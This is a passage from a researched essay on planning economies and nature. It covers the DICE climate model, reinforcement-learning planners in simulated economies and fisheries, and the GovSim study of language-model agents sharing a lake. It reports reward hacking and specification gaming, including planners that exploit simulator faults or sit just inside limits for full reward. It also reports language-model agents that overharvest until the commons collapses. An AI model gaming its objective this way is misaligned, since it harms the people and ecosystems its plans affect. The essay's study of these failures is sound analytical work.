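His strongest objection is that Sandbu's AI would learn from millions of transactions, which would not take place if the AI allocated everything. This is a strong argument against a planner that replaces all trade. It is weaker against one that sets prices and lets people decide what to buy, as Lange and Lerner proposed, because shortages and unsold stock would still reveal its mistakes.

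Electricity markets, which Pirrong himself mentions, are a working example of something in between. In parts of the United States, generators submit offers to a grid operator, and buyers submit bids. The operator's optimisation program then selects which plants run, sometimes for periods as short as five minutes. So a computer can plan a whole industry if the participants supply the figures, but it can take into account only what those figures include. A coal plant that pays nothing for its emissions has no reason to include them in its offer, so the program will run it ahead of a cleaner plant that costs slightly more.

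### When nature has no price

The same gap appears throughout the economy. In Hayek's example, people use less tin when it becomes scarce because its price rises. Nobody sells the services of wild bees, or of a marsh that cleans a town's water, so the people destroying them see no price rise as they decline. If rational decisions require prices, as Mises held, then markets can't produce rational decisions about the marsh either.

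Mises admitted in his 1920 essay that someone calculating the profit from a waterworks couldn't include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except by counting lost tourism. He thought this did little harm, because people could weigh the beauty directly against the money. That may work for one waterfall, but it is much harder for a chemical that affects thousands of species, most of them unknown to the people deciding.

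In *The Social Costs of Private Enterprise* (1950), the German-born economist K. William Kapp argued that firms regularly increase their profits by leaving others to bear the cost of dirty air, exhausted soil and polluted rivers. He therefore called capitalism "an economy of unpaid costs". He saw these externalities as a normal result of competition and thought governments should protect health and nature with minimum standards stated in physical terms.

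Otto Neurath, the Austrian philosopher whose proposals for a moneyless economy Mises was attacking, doubted that any single unit could settle such questions. His example was a choice between burning more coal and making people work harder. The answer depends partly on whether water and solar power will be able to replace coal, and on how much people now care if a later generation freezes. Neurath wanted *planning in physical units*, in which planners describe each plan in quantities such as tonnes, hours and homes, and people compare the plans as wholes.

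A defender of markets can answer that governments should create the missing prices, for example by selling a fixed number of pollution permits. That can work well, but someone outside the market still has to set the number. Hayek's argument also applies to the officials who set it, because much of what people know about a river or a fishing ground is local and unwritten, and planners don't gain that knowledge just because a resource has no price.

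### Half-Earth Socialism

Troy Vettese, an environmental historian, and Drew Pendergrass, an environmental engineer, turned Neurath's idea into a plan for the world in *Half-Earth Socialism* (2022). They reverse Hayek's argument that the market is too complex for anyone to control. They think nature is too complex to control, and conclude that people should control the economy to leave nature alone. They would return half the planet to the wild, run the rest on renewable energy, limit each person's energy use and largely end animal farming. Planners would use linear programming, a method of finding the best plan within a set of limits, to draft several plans in physical units. Elected representatives would then choose between them. The book draws on Cybersyn for day-to-day corrections.

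In an example with invented numbers, a country has 100 units of land and first reserves 50 for wildlife. Feeding everyone on plants takes 15 units, and feeding everyone on today's mixed diet takes 60, which is more than the country has left. If the country uses 5 units for solar power, two-thirds of the people can keep the mixed diet while the rest eat only plants. If it uses 30 units to grow crops for fuel instead, only one person in nine can keep the mixed diet. The computer rules out plans that need too much land, and voters choose among the rest. The gap between the diets is realistic, since Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek estimated in 2018 that a world without animal products would need about 76% less farmland.

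The figure of one half comes from the biologist E. O. Wilson. Ecologists often find that the number of species in a habitat rises with roughly the fourth root of its area. Protecting half the area would then keep about 84% of the species, which is far better than is likely on present trends but still loses about one in six. The choice of which half also matters, because deserts and ice would be the cheapest to set aside but would protect few species. The number of square kilometres protected would therefore be another poor proxy for a planner to rely on alone.

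Judith Schleicher and colleagues estimated in 2019 that protecting half of every type of land ecosystem could directly affect more than a billion people living in those areas. Vettese and Pendergrass don't want to evict them, but limits on farming or hunting would still change how they live. Such a government would also need enough support to come to power, and the geographer Matt Huber, reviewing the book in 2022, doubted that its programme could win over the working class.

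Planning in physical units doesn't make people report more honestly. A region that receives energy according to need has a reason to exaggerate its needs, and a world plan would leave no outside economy whose prices could expose the error. The book relies largely on democracy to solve this, since people who can see the plans and vote on them are supposed to correct them. Those voters could also decide to reduce the protected share from half to a third.

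## The DICE model and the warming it calls optimal

The American economist William Nordhaus measured the effects of climate change in a single unit, an approach Neurath had rejected for comparing plans. His model DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which he first published in 1992, converts every effect of warming into gained or lost consumption, then searches for the best path for the world. It is an *integrated assessment model*, a computer model that combines the economy and the climate in one set of equations. Nordhaus shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

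DICE is an optimiser of the world economy, but governments are free to ignore its results. The United States and other governments have used it to estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, which helps them decide whether a regulation is worth its cost. In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the group of US agencies that set the official estimate.

On the path calculated as optimal with the 2016 version of DICE, the planet warms by 3.5 °C by 2100, although governments had agreed in Paris to keep warming well below 2 °C. Later versions give an optimal path with less warming, mainly because economists changed the model's inputs.

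### From output to warming and back

DICE moves in five-year steps. In each step, the world produces a single good, which people can consume or invest. Production releases greenhouse gases, which warm the planet, and warming destroys part of later output. For each step, the solver chooses how much to invest and what share of emissions to prevent. Preventing emissions uses up output now but reduces later damage.

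The central equation is

Q = (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω)Y.

Y is what the world could produce with a stable climate and no spending on emission cuts. Ω (omega) is the share of output that warming destroys, Λ (lambda) is the share that emission cuts use up, and Q is what remains. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes a version in which preventing all emissions would have cost about 11% of world output in 2020. The cost rises with roughly the 2.6th power of the share prevented, so preventing half would have cost about 1.8%.

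The solver looks for the path with the highest total welfare. The model converts consumption per person into a welfare score that rises more slowly as people get richer, multiplies it by the population, gives later periods less weight and adds up the results. On the optimal path, unless another limit prevents it, preventing one more tonne of emissions costs as much as the future damage it avoids. Economists call the damage from one more tonne the *social cost of carbon*. DICE calculates it from shadow prices, and in the 2023 version it is $50 a tonne for 2020 on the optimal path.

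No equation in DICE describes a forest, a fish stock or a species. The living world can affect the plan only through Ω.

### What 3 °C of warming costs

A *damage function* is a formula that converts warming into lost output. The 2016 version of DICE uses

Ω = 0.00236 × T²,

where T is the rise in average global temperature since pre-industrial times. At 3 °C, the loss is 0.00236 × 9, or about 2.1% of output. An economy growing by 2% a year makes that up in about a year. At 6 °C the loss is 8.5%, and the formula doesn't reach a loss of half of output until 14.6 °C.

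Nordhaus does not defend the formula at such temperatures. Barrage and Nordhaus warn that their own version was fitted to estimates for warming of up to 4 °C and is unsuitable above that. They also list effects that it leaves out at any temperature. It depends only on how warm the planet is, so it gives the same damage for 3 °C of warming whether that takes fifty years or five hundred. A forest that has to spread towards cooler ground may survive only if the warming is slow enough.

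In the 2023 version, the coefficient is 0.003467 and the loss at 3 °C is 3.1% of output. Published studies of climate damage account for 1.6 points of this, and a study of tipping points in the climate system adds 1 point. The modellers added the last 0.5 points by judgement, to cover what the studies leave out. They say the studies generally omit biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest. That half a percent of output therefore has to cover nearly all the damage an ecologist would fear, as well as everything else the studies omit.

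Other economists have estimated much larger losses from the same literature. Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner, in *Few and not so far between*, found that earlier reviews had counted repeated versions of one estimate as separate evidence, which made damage appear to rise more slowly with temperature than it does. Their preferred curve gives a loss of 6.7% at 3 °C.

### The Ramsey formula

DICE derives its discount rate from a formula named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

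d = δ + ηg.

The growth rate of consumption per person is g. *Pure time preference*, δ (delta), is the rate at which the model marks down people's wellbeing merely because they live later. η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and if η is 1.45, it is worth 37% as much.

Nordhaus used δ = 1.5% and η = 1.45 in the 2016 version. With growth of 2% a year, the discount rate is 4.4%, and $1 million of damage in a hundred years counts as about $13,500 today. *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* (Hänsel, Drupp and Johansson, 2020) used an earlier survey of 173 experts, whose median answers were δ = 0.5% and η = 1. These give a rate of 2.5%, so the same damage counts as about $84,600.

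Nordhaus chose his values so that the model matches interest rates and returns in real markets. He reasons that if money spent on emission cuts would earn more elsewhere, people should invest it there and leave their descendants richer. Clark's whale owner reasons the same way when he kills the whales and puts the money in the bank. The argument assumes that somebody will actually save the money for those descendants, and that money can compensate them for what they lose.

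Many economists instead treat δ as a moral choice and set it at or near zero, because they see no reason why people born later should count for less. But if the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live counts equally, the present generation may have to save far more than most people would accept.

### How the recommended warming fell from 3.5 °C

Hänsel and colleagues kept the structure of DICE-2016 and updated it one part at a time. They first replaced its climate equations, which overstated how much carbon dioxide stays in the air when total emissions are fairly low, and so made low temperatures look harder to reach than they are. The correction reduced the recommended warming in 2100 from 3.5 °C to just under 3 °C, with no change to the economics.

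Howard and Sterner's damage curve then lowered the figure to 2.2 °C. With Nordhaus's discounting still in place, a lower path for methane and other gases brought it to 2.0 °C. The final two changes made little difference. One allowed large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from 2050, over a century earlier than before, and the other limited how fast emissions can fall.

| Version | Output lost at 3 °C | Discounting | Recommended warming in 2100 |
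|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-2016 | 2.1% | δ = 1.5%, η = 1.45 | 3.5 °C |
| DICE-2016, median expert values | 2.1% | δ = 0.5%, η = 1 | 2.5 °C |
| DICE-2023 | 3.1% | about 4.5% at first, then falling | 2.6 °C |
| Hänsel and colleagues | 6.7% | δ = 1.5%, η = 1.45 | 2.0 °C |
| Hänsel and colleagues, median expert values | 6.7% | δ = 0.5%, η = 1 | 1.4 °C |

Discounting had the largest effect of any single change. Hänsel and colleagues also ran the updated model with each expert's pair of values. About three-quarters of these runs kept warming in 2100 below 2 °C, and about a third kept it below 1.5 °C.

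Nordhaus's own recommendation has also fallen. DICE-2023 raises the damage estimate, has a new carbon cycle, and lets the solver reduce other greenhouse gases as well as carbon dioxide. The optimum still depends heavily on the discount rate. In a preliminary version of *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2023), Barrage and Nordhaus found an optimum of 1.85 °C at a constant rate of 1% and 3.03 °C at 5%.

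The versions also disagree about what is possible. Barrage and Nordhaus call a 1.5 °C limit infeasible because emissions would have to fall almost to zero within five years, which could mean losing about three-quarters of world output. In Hänsel and colleagues' version, the temperature passes 1.5 °C for a while, then falls as machines and new forests remove carbon dioxide from the air. DICE-2023 rules out such net removal until after 2120. Whether removal on that scale will work is uncertain, and running the solver can't settle the question because the modeller has to assume an answer first.

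Models other than DICE also give low optima. In *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature*, Wijst, Bosello and Dasgupta used new damage estimates in three models and found optimal warming below 2 °C with central assumptions. They could not include biodiversity loss.

### When more goods cannot replace nature

In the preliminary paper, Nordhaus and Barrage write that "consumption" covers environmental services as well as market goods, and may include the welfare of other species. But DICE has only one good, so the loss of a coral reef appears in the model as a reduction in that good, and the output of a few more factories can make up for it.

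Economists call this *substitutability*, the extent to which more of one thing makes up for less of another. Suppose people value goods, C, and nature, E, and each equals 1 today. If goods can always replace nature at the same rate, wellbeing might be 0.9C + 0.1E. If nature is hard to replace, it might be 1 divided by (0.9/C + 0.1/E). Both formulas equal 1 today and give nature a weight of a tenth. The table shows how much wellbeing falls when half of nature disappears.

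| | With today's goods | With seven times as many goods |
|---|---|---|
| Goods replace nature easily | 5% | 0.8% |
| Nature is hard to replace | 9% | 30% |

A century of 2% growth produces about seven times as many goods. This growth makes the loss of nature almost irrelevant when goods can easily replace nature, but makes the loss worse when they cannot, because people then have plenty of goods but too little nature. In the second formula, wellbeing can never exceed 10 times E, however many goods the world produces.

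This also affects discounting. In the second formula, the value of nature relative to goods rises with the square of C/E. If goods grow by 2% a year and nature stays constant, nature's relative value rises by about 4% a year, which almost cancels Nordhaus's discount rate of 4.4%. A planner who ignores this will treat a marsh in 2126 as nearly worthless, even though people then might pay a great deal for one.

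Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson added a scarce environmental good to DICE in "An Even Sterner Review" (2008). They found that the good's rising relative price can justify emission cuts as large as a low discount rate does, even if the discount rate is left unchanged. Moritz Drupp and Martin Hänsel revisited the question in "Relative Prices and Climate Policy" (2021), using the evidence they considered most reliable. In their central case, the effect is equivalent to lowering the rate of pure time preference by 0.6 percentage points, and the social cost of carbon rises by more than half.

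Bernardo Bastien-Olvera and Frances Moore's version of the model, GreenDICE, goes further by treating nature as a stock that warming depletes. It can also include what people would pay to keep a species in existence even if they never see or use it. According to Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, including this value lowers the optimal warming in 2100 to about 1.5 °C. The runs used the same 1.5% pure time preference as Nordhaus.

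These results depend on two quantities that are hard to measure. Researchers usually ask people what they would pay to save a species, and the answers can vary with the wording of the question. The surveys tend to suggest that nature is easier to replace than the second formula assumes. But they cover small losses in a world that still has most of its nature, and people may answer differently once little is left.

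### Catastrophic tails

The standard version of DICE leaves out uncertainty about the climate. It assumes that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C, although scientists can't rule out much greater warming. Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that these unlikely outcomes could matter more than all the likely ones.

His argument depends on how quickly the probabilities shrink. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone who has lost nine-tenths of their consumption. A 1% chance of such a loss therefore adds 1 (0.01 × 100) to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future. A 0.1% chance that consumption falls to a hundredth adds another 10, and a 0.01% chance that it falls to a thousandth adds another 100. If each worse disaster is ten times less likely but adds ten times as much, the total has no limit. A planner who maximised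 expected welfare would then give up almost anything today to have one more dollar in the worst case.

Economists call this a *fat tail*. If each step made the disaster a thousand times less likely instead of ten times, the contributions would be 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, for a total of about 1.1. Weitzman argued that we know too little about extreme warming to assume the safer pattern. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

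Nordhaus replied the same year in "An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem". He pointed out that the theorem requires a fat enough tail and a value of consumption that rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that accepted both would have to spend almost everything it had on reducing a minute risk from asteroids, and on every similar risk. People don't behave like this, even when their own lives are at stake. He also tried extreme values in DICE and found that a catastrophe occurred only if the climate was sensitive, damage rose very steeply, and governments did nothing as they learned how bad things were.

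The reply refutes the claim that the expected loss is literally infinite, which Weitzman did not want readers to take at face value either, but the tail still matters. If the planner in the example ignores any fall in consumption to below a hundredth of what it was, the total is 11, and moving the cutoff to a thousandth raises the total to 111. No data can show where to set the cutoff. Nordhaus's confidence that governments would react in time is also less reassuring for damage that they can't reverse, such as extinction.

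A temperature limit is one way to insure against such outcomes without estimating them. When Barrage and Nordhaus ran DICE-2023 with a 2 °C limit, the present value of the world's consumption was $6,647 trillion, less than 0.2% below the $6,659 trillion on the optimal path. They describe the "wealth hill" as flat near its top, meaning that quite different policies give almost the same result. The limit is the better plan if the model leaves out benefits of keeping warming to 2 °C that are worth more than that difference.

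### What a more capable solver would change

A more powerful AI using the same equations would recommend the same warming. The preliminary version of DICE-2023 took 12 seconds to run eleven 500-year scenarios on a 2021 desktop computer. Its algorithm doesn't guarantee the best plan, but Barrage and Nordhaus say they have seen no sign of a better one in years of use. The solver also already has perfect foresight. As *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* explains, each of its decisions takes into account the exact costs of later damage and later emission cuts.

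More computing power could, however, allow better equations. Detailed climate models are too slow to run thousands of times inside an economic optimiser, which is one reason DICE represents the planet with a few simple formulas. With enough computing power, a planner could use a model that includes many regions, as RICE-N already does, along with separate stocks of forests and fish and a wide range of possible climates. The model could then show that a plan empties a fishery, which DICE can't.

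Somebody would still have to decide how much the fishery matters. Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?*, applied *reinforcement learning*, which trains a program by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, to a climate-economy model with only three equations. They tried four learning algorithms and three reward functions, and the policies differed significantly. When the reward included a penalty for intervening in the economy, for example, the program did nothing as often as it could. A better algorithm may collect more of a given reward, but people would still have to decide what to reward.

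AI could also change the growth rate in the Ramsey formula. If it raised growth from 2% to 10% a year, Nordhaus's 2016 values would give a discount rate of 16% instead of 4.4%. Damage in DICE grows with the economy, which partly offsets the higher discount rate, but a loss of 1% of output in fifty years would still count as only about 0.07% of today's output, compared with 0.31% at the slower growth rate. With the experts' η of 1, the loss counts as about 0.8% at either growth rate. Faster growth would also raise emissions, so it could raise or lower the recommended temperature. But a planner with Nordhaus's values would give distant damage less weight while the economy became able to cause more of it.

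Giving the planner authority to enforce a carbon price would matter more than improving its solver. DICE assumes that every country applies the same carbon price, but countries are not required to do so. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that current policies amount to a global price of about $6 a tonne and lead to 3.6 °C of warming by 2100. An AI planner that enforced their optimal path would protect the climate better than governments do now. But it would exceed a 2 °C limit to gain less than 0.2% of consumption, unless somebody had made the limit a constraint.

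## Learning algorithms as planners in simulated economies

The solver in DICE chooses investment and emission cuts for the whole world, and the modelled economy carries them out exactly. A real planner sets taxes or prices, and people look for ways to pay less. Researchers have studied this problem by using reinforcement learning to train a planner inside a simulated economy where workers or firms also learn.

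### How a planner and its taxpayers learn together

A reinforcement-learning program starts by acting almost at random. At each step it receives data about the simulated world, takes an action and gets a reward from a formula the researchers wrote. Training then makes the program more likely to repeat actions that led to high total rewards.

Training a planner alongside simulated workers is harder because each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. If taxes are high before the workers have learned to earn much, they may learn that work isn't worth the effort and stop working. The planner would then learn the best tax for an inactive workforce.

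*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), a project led by the software company Salesforce, solved this by training the workers first. Work took no effort at first, and taxes came in gradually. The tax rates were close to random, so the workers learned to respond to almost any rate before the planner began looking for good ones.

In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas argued that past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Simulated economies address this objection because their workers also adapt to new policies, but the planner's results are useful only if those workers adapt as real people would.

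### The AI Economist

In the simulation, four or ten workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses for coins. More skilled workers earn more per house. In training, the skilled workers became builders and the rest became gatherers who sold them materials, although no rule required them to specialise. Each simulation lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. The planner, which can observe the workers' trades but not their skills, sets a tax rate for every income bracket at the start of each year and shares the revenue equally among the workers.

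Zheng and colleagues tried two objectives. One multiplied equality by productivity. The other averaged the workers' wellbeing, giving more weight to those with low incomes.

In a first test, the planner learned almost the same tax rates as a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, in a simple economy where that formula gives the best tax. In the economy with four trading workers, it outperformed Saez's formula by 12% on equality times productivity and by 8% on wellbeing. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6% and 2%. Saez's formula assumes that each worker's response to a tax leaves the others unaffected. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder's income led that builder to buy less wood and stone, so the gatherers earned less too.

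The workers also learned to avoid tax. In the four-worker economy, the planner set its highest rates on middle incomes and lower rates on most of the incomes above them. Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins a year and 10% on anything more. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, while one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 60. High earners in the simulation shifted their income between years in this way. They didn't do it under tax rates modelled on the US federal system, where rates rise with income and earning more in one year and less in the next would have increased their tax.

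The planner achieved its gains despite this avoidance. But Zheng and colleagues say they can't give an intuitive explanation of the planner's tax rates, because the economy is too complex. A parliament asked to approve such rates would have to trust the simulation. The researchers say their results are not ready for use as policy.

Neither objective included anything ecological, and adding an ecological goal would have made no difference in this economy. Wood and stone reappear at random on the same squares however much the workers take, so no tax policy could have destroyed the forest. A planner that does very well in this simulation could therefore still ruin a real forest.

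### Setting the price of fish

*AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) simulates a fish market in which the stocks can run out. Eight harvesters catch four kinds of fish and sell them to buyers with limited budgets. A planner sets the price of each kind. It observes the size of every stock, how hard each harvester is fishing, and the buyers' budgets and preferences. Each harvester observes only the most recent prices and its own effort and income.

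A stock left alone settles at a natural level S. If w fish remain after the catch, the next season's stock is

w × e^(g(1 − w/S)),

where g is the growth rate, set at 1. With S = 100, a fleet that always leaves 43 fish will find 76 the next season and can take 33 every time. No other plan gives a larger lasting catch, so the most productive stock is about 24% below its natural level.

The planner's reward was a weighted sum of four terms: the harvesters' average income, the buyers' average benefit, fairness, and a penalty for how far the most depleted stock had fallen below its natural level. Each weight could range from 0 to 1. Danassis and colleagues compared the planner with market-clearing prices, at which buyers spend their whole budgets and every fish sells. The income and benefit figures below come from the setting with plentiful fish.

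| How prices were set | Harvesters' income | Buyers' benefit | Lowest stock, plentiful fish | Lowest stock, scarce fish | Scarce runs where a stock ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-clearing | baseline | baseline | 34% below natural level | 97% below | 9.8% |
| Planner, all weights 1 | −7.4% | −7.0% | 28.5% below | 82% below | 4.6% |
| Planner, stock penalty only | −31.4% | +1.2% | 26% below | 63% below | 2.2% |

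Fairness hardly changed, because every version divided income and fish almost equally. The other extremes hurt one side. When the reward counted only the buyers' benefit, that benefit rose by 15% while the harvesters' income fell by 73%.

The planner protected fish much better than the market did. But when fish were scarce and the terms in its objective had equal weights, it still left the most depleted stock 82% below its natural level. The objective added the fish stock to income, so a gain in income could make up for a loss of fish, whereas a constraint on the stock would have ruled out that trade-off.

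Even a planner rewarded only for protecting the fish stock sometimes failed to preserve it. The planner could change prices but couldn't close the fishery, and since fishing cost the harvesters nothing, a low price gave them little reason to stop.

The planner's prices also differed from market-clearing prices by an average of 170% to 437%, depending on the fish. Danassis and colleagues therefore added a penalty for departing from market prices, which reduced the difference to between 17% and 20%. They suggest that this "nudge" is a more realistic way to introduce the system, and say that it doesn't significantly affect the other results. But in their appendix, the lowest stock is 33.6% below its natural level with the nudge, compared with 28.7% without it and about 34% under market prices, so the nudge removed nearly all of the benefit to the fish.

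They also prove that market-clearing prices can lead even a single harvester who plans ahead to fish at full effort throughout, like Clark's owner of the whales. But their condition is very demanding. In their five-year example, buyers must spend over 47 times as much in the first month as in any later month, and spending must keep falling almost as steeply after that. The simulations are therefore better evidence of the danger.

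### Steering a small model of the Earth

*Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues, 2019) had already put one planner in charge of a whole simulated planet. Its simpler model, called AYS after its variables, is the three-equation model that Wolf and colleagues later used. A is the amount of carbon in the air above the pre-industrial level, Y is the world's yearly output, and S is accumulated knowledge of renewable energy, which makes that energy cheaper.

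The simulated economy grows by 3% a year, minus 0.00857 percentage points for every gigatonne of excess carbon. Wolf and colleagues give starting values of 240 gigatonnes of excess carbon and $70 trillion of output, so growth begins at about 0.9%. Fossil fuels supply about 98% of energy and release 10 gigatonnes of carbon a year, and natural processes remove about 5.

The planner must keep carbon below 345 gigatonnes and output above $40 trillion. At the starting pace, carbon would pass its limit in about twenty years. Each year the planner can do nothing, make renewable energy cheaper relative to fossil fuels, halve the basic growth rate to 1.5%, or take both measures. Halving the rate at the start makes the economy shrink by about 0.6% a year, so the planner can't do this for long without approaching the output limit.

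Strnad and colleagues tried two reward functions. The first gave 1 for every step within both limits and 0 otherwise. The second gave a larger reward the further the world was from the limits.

A planner trained long enough with the second reward always reached a future of renewable energy and endless growth. With the first reward, some runs ended there, but others settled into a fossil-fuelled economy just inside the limits. The planner then had to keep intervening forever to stay within them, and the world could no longer reach the safer future. The planner still received the full reward, which was the same for a year near the limits as for a year far from them, so it had no reason to move further away.

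In both successful futures, the planner had to slow growth and promote renewable energy at the start, then stop slowing growth at the right time. It found safe routes from the starting point that were impossible according to an earlier method, which divided the possible states into a grid. Near the limits, it did this partly by rapidly switching a policy on and off, which had the effect of a smaller, steady tax. A real government couldn't run its energy policy that way, but it could set a smaller tax.

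Strnad and colleagues also used a larger model with seven variables, including population and the carbon held in plants and soils. The planner protected nature throughout, subsidised renewables most of the time and delayed the carbon tax, because an immediate tax would have pushed consumption below its minimum. Earlier in training, it had often done nothing between years 20 and 60. This looked safe for decades, but carbon passed its limit after more than 100 years. The planner learned to act early only with many more training runs.

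This larger model's formula for human wellbeing includes a term for the services ecosystems provide, but Strnad and colleagues set its weight to zero. Protecting nature therefore increased the planner's reward only through its effects on carbon and the economy. A plantation that stored as much carbon as an old forest, with the same economic effects, would have produced the same reward.

They chose how heavily to discount later rewards by testing which settings helped the program learn, although economists have argued for decades about the ethics of that choice. Their discount factor was 0.96 per step. If a step is a year, this is equivalent to a discount rate of about 4.2%, close to the one Nordhaus used in 2016.

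### What later work changed

Wolf and colleagues confirmed the case for acting early. In about three-quarters of the first 50 steps, their successful planners both slowed growth and promoted renewable energy, and in the rest they only promoted renewable energy. They used both policies even when doing so cut that year's reward by three-quarters. But some starting points seemed bound to fail whatever the planner did, because output grew before there was enough renewable energy to supply it.

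They also raised the carbon limit from 345 to 600 gigatonnes. In the model's equations, the stagnant fossil-fuelled economy settles at $48 trillion of output and 350 gigatonnes of excess carbon, which is 5 gigatonnes over the old limit but far below the new one.

Modelling a single planner for the whole Earth also assumes that every country obeys it. *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) divides the AYS economy among several planners who share the atmosphere as a commons, and restores the limit of 345. When the planners worked towards the same goal, they reached the desirable future in over 90% of tests. When they competed, for example because some had opposing rewards, they rarely reached it, and better learning by each planner didn't solve the problem.

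Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, looked for rules that would help such planners cooperate. Their model, RICE-N, divides the world into fictitious regions, each with a learning program that sets its savings, emission cuts, trade and tariffs. Before acting, the regions can negotiate. In the simplest procedure, each region offers every other region a deal in which both promise a minimum emission cut. Any region that accepts must keep all its promises.

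Temperatures rose less with these negotiations than without them. But the software made the promises binding by removing every action that would break them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no authority can do this to a real country. They suggest more realistic rules, such as letting regions punish a broken promise with tariffs, or forming a *climate club*, whose members all cut emissions and impose tariffs on outsiders.

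They then organised a competition to find better rules and published its proceedings in 2023. A jury from fields including law, economics and environmental science judged some of the entries on feasibility and fairness as well as on their scores. The score combined temperature and economic output but didn't measure the state of forests, fisheries or species, so an agreement could have won even if it did them great harm.

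The competition also invited criticism of the model itself. Jobst Heitzig, who had worked with Strnad, and his colleagues recommended adding social factors and groups within each country. Each region in RICE-N has one set of preferences, so the model can't represent a government that signs an agreement and then loses an election over fuel prices. They also proposed that countries make commitments that bind them only if others commit enough too. The competition produced ideas for negotiators, but no evidence that real countries would keep these agreements.

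More recently, Seth Karten and colleagues used a language model as the planner in *LLM Economist* (2025). It proposed taxes for up to a hundred simulated workers, also played by language models, whose incomes and backgrounds followed US census data. The planner again did better than Saez's formula. A language model can at least give reasons for its proposals, though these may not be the real causes of its choices. The planner's objective was still the workers' wellbeing, with no term for the environment.

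### From the simulation to a real economy

These planners are given information that no government has. Danassis and colleagues tested theirs with 10% errors in the buyers' preferences and the harvesters' effort, and it still protected the fish. But it was always given the exact size of each stock, and errors in that figure are more dangerous. Suppose a planner in their fishery is given a stock of 76 and approves the largest sustainable catch, 33, each season, when the true stock is 70. After five seasons the stock has fallen only to 66, a change that a survey could easily miss. The decline then speeds up, and the last fish are gone in the thirteenth season.

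Planners that get new data each season could correct such an error, if the data are good enough. Strnad and colleagues found that their planner could succeed with data on only population, capital and renewable knowledge, though it took longer to learn. Random errors in the data were much more harmful, particularly in the larger model. Missing data may therefore be less of a problem than wrong data, such as the figures the Soviet whaling fleets reported.

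The equations are also far simpler than real ecosystems. No species in the Danassis fishery eats another, and a stock grows fastest, relative to its size, when it is almost gone. Real populations can do the opposite if the few survivors struggle to find mates. A planner trained in this simulation would act as if almost any stock would recover quickly.

A capable optimiser makes such errors worse, because it looks for the plans that score highest, and some of those score highly by mistake. Suppose a planner can choose among 1,000 policies that are all truly worth 100, but the simulator's estimates are off by a random amount, typically about 10. The best-looking policy will appear to be worth about 132. With a million policies, the best-looking one will appear to be worth about 149, but the country will still get 100. Decision theorists call this the *optimiser's curse*.

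When the simulator's errors vary in size, the search also tends to favour the plans it models least accurately. In other fields, such searches have exploited software faults. Joel Lehman and colleagues described several cases in 2018, including simulated creatures that reached impossible speeds by twitching to accumulate small errors in the physics simulation.

The AYS model has such a loophole, because once energy is renewable, output can grow forever without using any land, metal or water. Growth of 3% a year would make the economy about 2.6 million times larger in 500 years. The planner rewarded for distance from the limits steers the economy toward this future because nothing in the equations makes it harmful. Its advice for the next twenty years could still be sensible, since acting early doesn't depend on endless growth. But the model can't show how such an economy would affect the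 living world.

Researchers can reduce these problems by training a planner on many different simulators, so that a plan has to work in all of them. This protects against errors that differ between simulators, but not against an omission they share. Wolf and colleagues tried a limited version of this by changing their model's parameters slightly in every run. Two of their four algorithms performed well, while the other two performed much worse than before.

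Training also depends on failure. The fishery planner learned over 2,400 runs, and whenever a stock ran out, the program restored all the fish and started again. Strnad's planner learned over as many as 10,000 runs. A government could limit the risk by trying a trained planner in one fishery first. The government would then learn how local crews respond, but not what happens when every fleet in an ocean is adapting to the same prices.

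## Language models in charge of fisheries and other living resources

The simulated planner that set fish prices needed thousands of practice runs, but a large language model can start work once an operator describes the job in a few paragraphs. The model replies with a catch limit, a price or an order. A model that takes actions in such a role over many steps is called a *language-model agent*. Its objective comes partly from the operator's words and partly from habits it acquired in training. Nobody wrote these habits down, and they may appear only after many decisions. Researchers have therefore given such agents small simulated resources to manage and recorded how long the resources lasted.

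### Five agents and one lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a commons. In the fishing version, a lake starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The software carries out all five decisions at once and reports each agent's catch, and then the agents can talk. The remaining fish then double, up to a maximum of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months.

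If every agent takes 10 tons, 50 tons remain and the lake refills completely. If every agent takes 12 tons, a fifth more, 40 remain, so the second month starts with 80. Another 12 tons each leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the lake no longer holds 12 tons for everyone, and the agents destroy the fishery by emptying it.

In the other two versions, shepherds share a pasture and factory owners share a river that their production pollutes. All three versions use the same arithmetic. The instructions explained the rules without encouraging greed or cooperation. Piatti and colleagues ran each version five times per model, so each percentage in the table's second column is a share of 15 runs.

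| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Share of the best possible harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 55% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 49% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 52% |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 30% |
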